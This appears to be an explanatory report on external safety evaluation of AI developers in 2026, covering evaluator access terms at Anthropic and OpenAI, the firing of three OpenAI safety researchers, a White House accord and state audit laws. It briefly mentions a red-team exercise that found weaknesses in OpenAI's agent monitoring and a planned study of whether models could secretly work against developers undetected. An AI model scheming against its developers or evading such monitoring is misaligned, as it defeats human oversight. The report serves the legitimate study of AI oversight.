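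Later in October, Anthropic agreed to terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

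Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review. This arrangement lets trust develop gradually, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to please the company during its first job.

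Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access and compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic offered METR these terms voluntarily.

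### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

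Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as accusing him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. OpenAI rejects both men's accounts. It maintains that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

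Both sides could be partly right. An employee who works with investigators has to judge what the investigators need to know, and might in good faith share something that the company considers secret. OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the information it wants to protect. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the researchers committed serious breaches or OpenAI used minor ones as a pretext.

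The dismissals could make evaluation harder whichever account is true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An evaluator relies on employees to mention problems it did not know to ask about. If employees answer only direct questions, the evaluator can miss the most important facts despite excellent formal access.

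The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new weaknesses.

### What OpenAI allowed in November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

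- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find faults.

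Goodfire will publish what it finds, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

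The rules for talking to employees may be the greater obstacle. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which retells an NPR report, says that evaluators may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and that they cannot read its internal messages. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no settled standard for embedded evaluation. It also says it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen.

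The table compares the terms of five recent assessments.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | One model and its reasoning, with OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report. |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Agents' messages and transcripts, mostly from one week | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information. |
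| SecureBio at Anthropic, October 2026 | Material for a narrow review of one chapter | Anthropic has to approve the review. |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR, apart from narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on employees' statements |

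METR appears in three rows with the same policy on payment, but its freedom to publish differs in each because the developers' terms differ. METR has understood for years that this dependence on developers' terms is a weakness. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it explained that its early work with developers was informal, and called for formal arrangements that would commit them to giving access.

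### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the reports. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that the companies already take some of these steps or had promised to.

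According to National Law Review, the accord does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test, or whether anyone must publish their reports. It also does not require a company to stop a release after a bad report.

The Cato Institute sees companies' freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage because a technical expert still reviews a company's claims, without the usual problems of government licensing. That might work if customers or courts could tell a good audit from a bad one. Without published reports, a company has little reason to pay for a stricter auditor.

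Administration officials and the signatories met on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA reports that, besides hiring an external auditor, the companies must announce by 31 December how they will put internal controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. Some auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, but the assessments under those agreements cover particular risks, and none is a general audit of its controls.

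### State laws that require or license audits

Illinois has gone further than the accord. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance. MINT Research reports that the duty begins on 1 January 2028 and that developers must publish summaries. Developers will no longer be able to turn every auditor away, but because they commission the audits themselves, they can still avoid auditors with a reputation for strictness. The summaries may also omit details in the full reports.

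California has focused on who may check AI developers. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. CNBC reports that one sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations" and the other a state register of AI auditors. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed in 2025 that the government license such organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom also helped to draft a similar provision in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

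Anthropic supported both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Their support does not show that the laws are weak, since a company that already admits evaluators may want its rivals to bear the same burden. It may also prefer choosing a licensed evaluator to being assigned a government inspector.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their models. Licensing evaluators would help if the state withdrew licences from lenient ones, although the threat of losing a licence did not stop false reports in Gujarat. A state that keeps a register of auditors could also assign one to each developer, as the Gujarat experiment did with plants, and require the developer to grant access.
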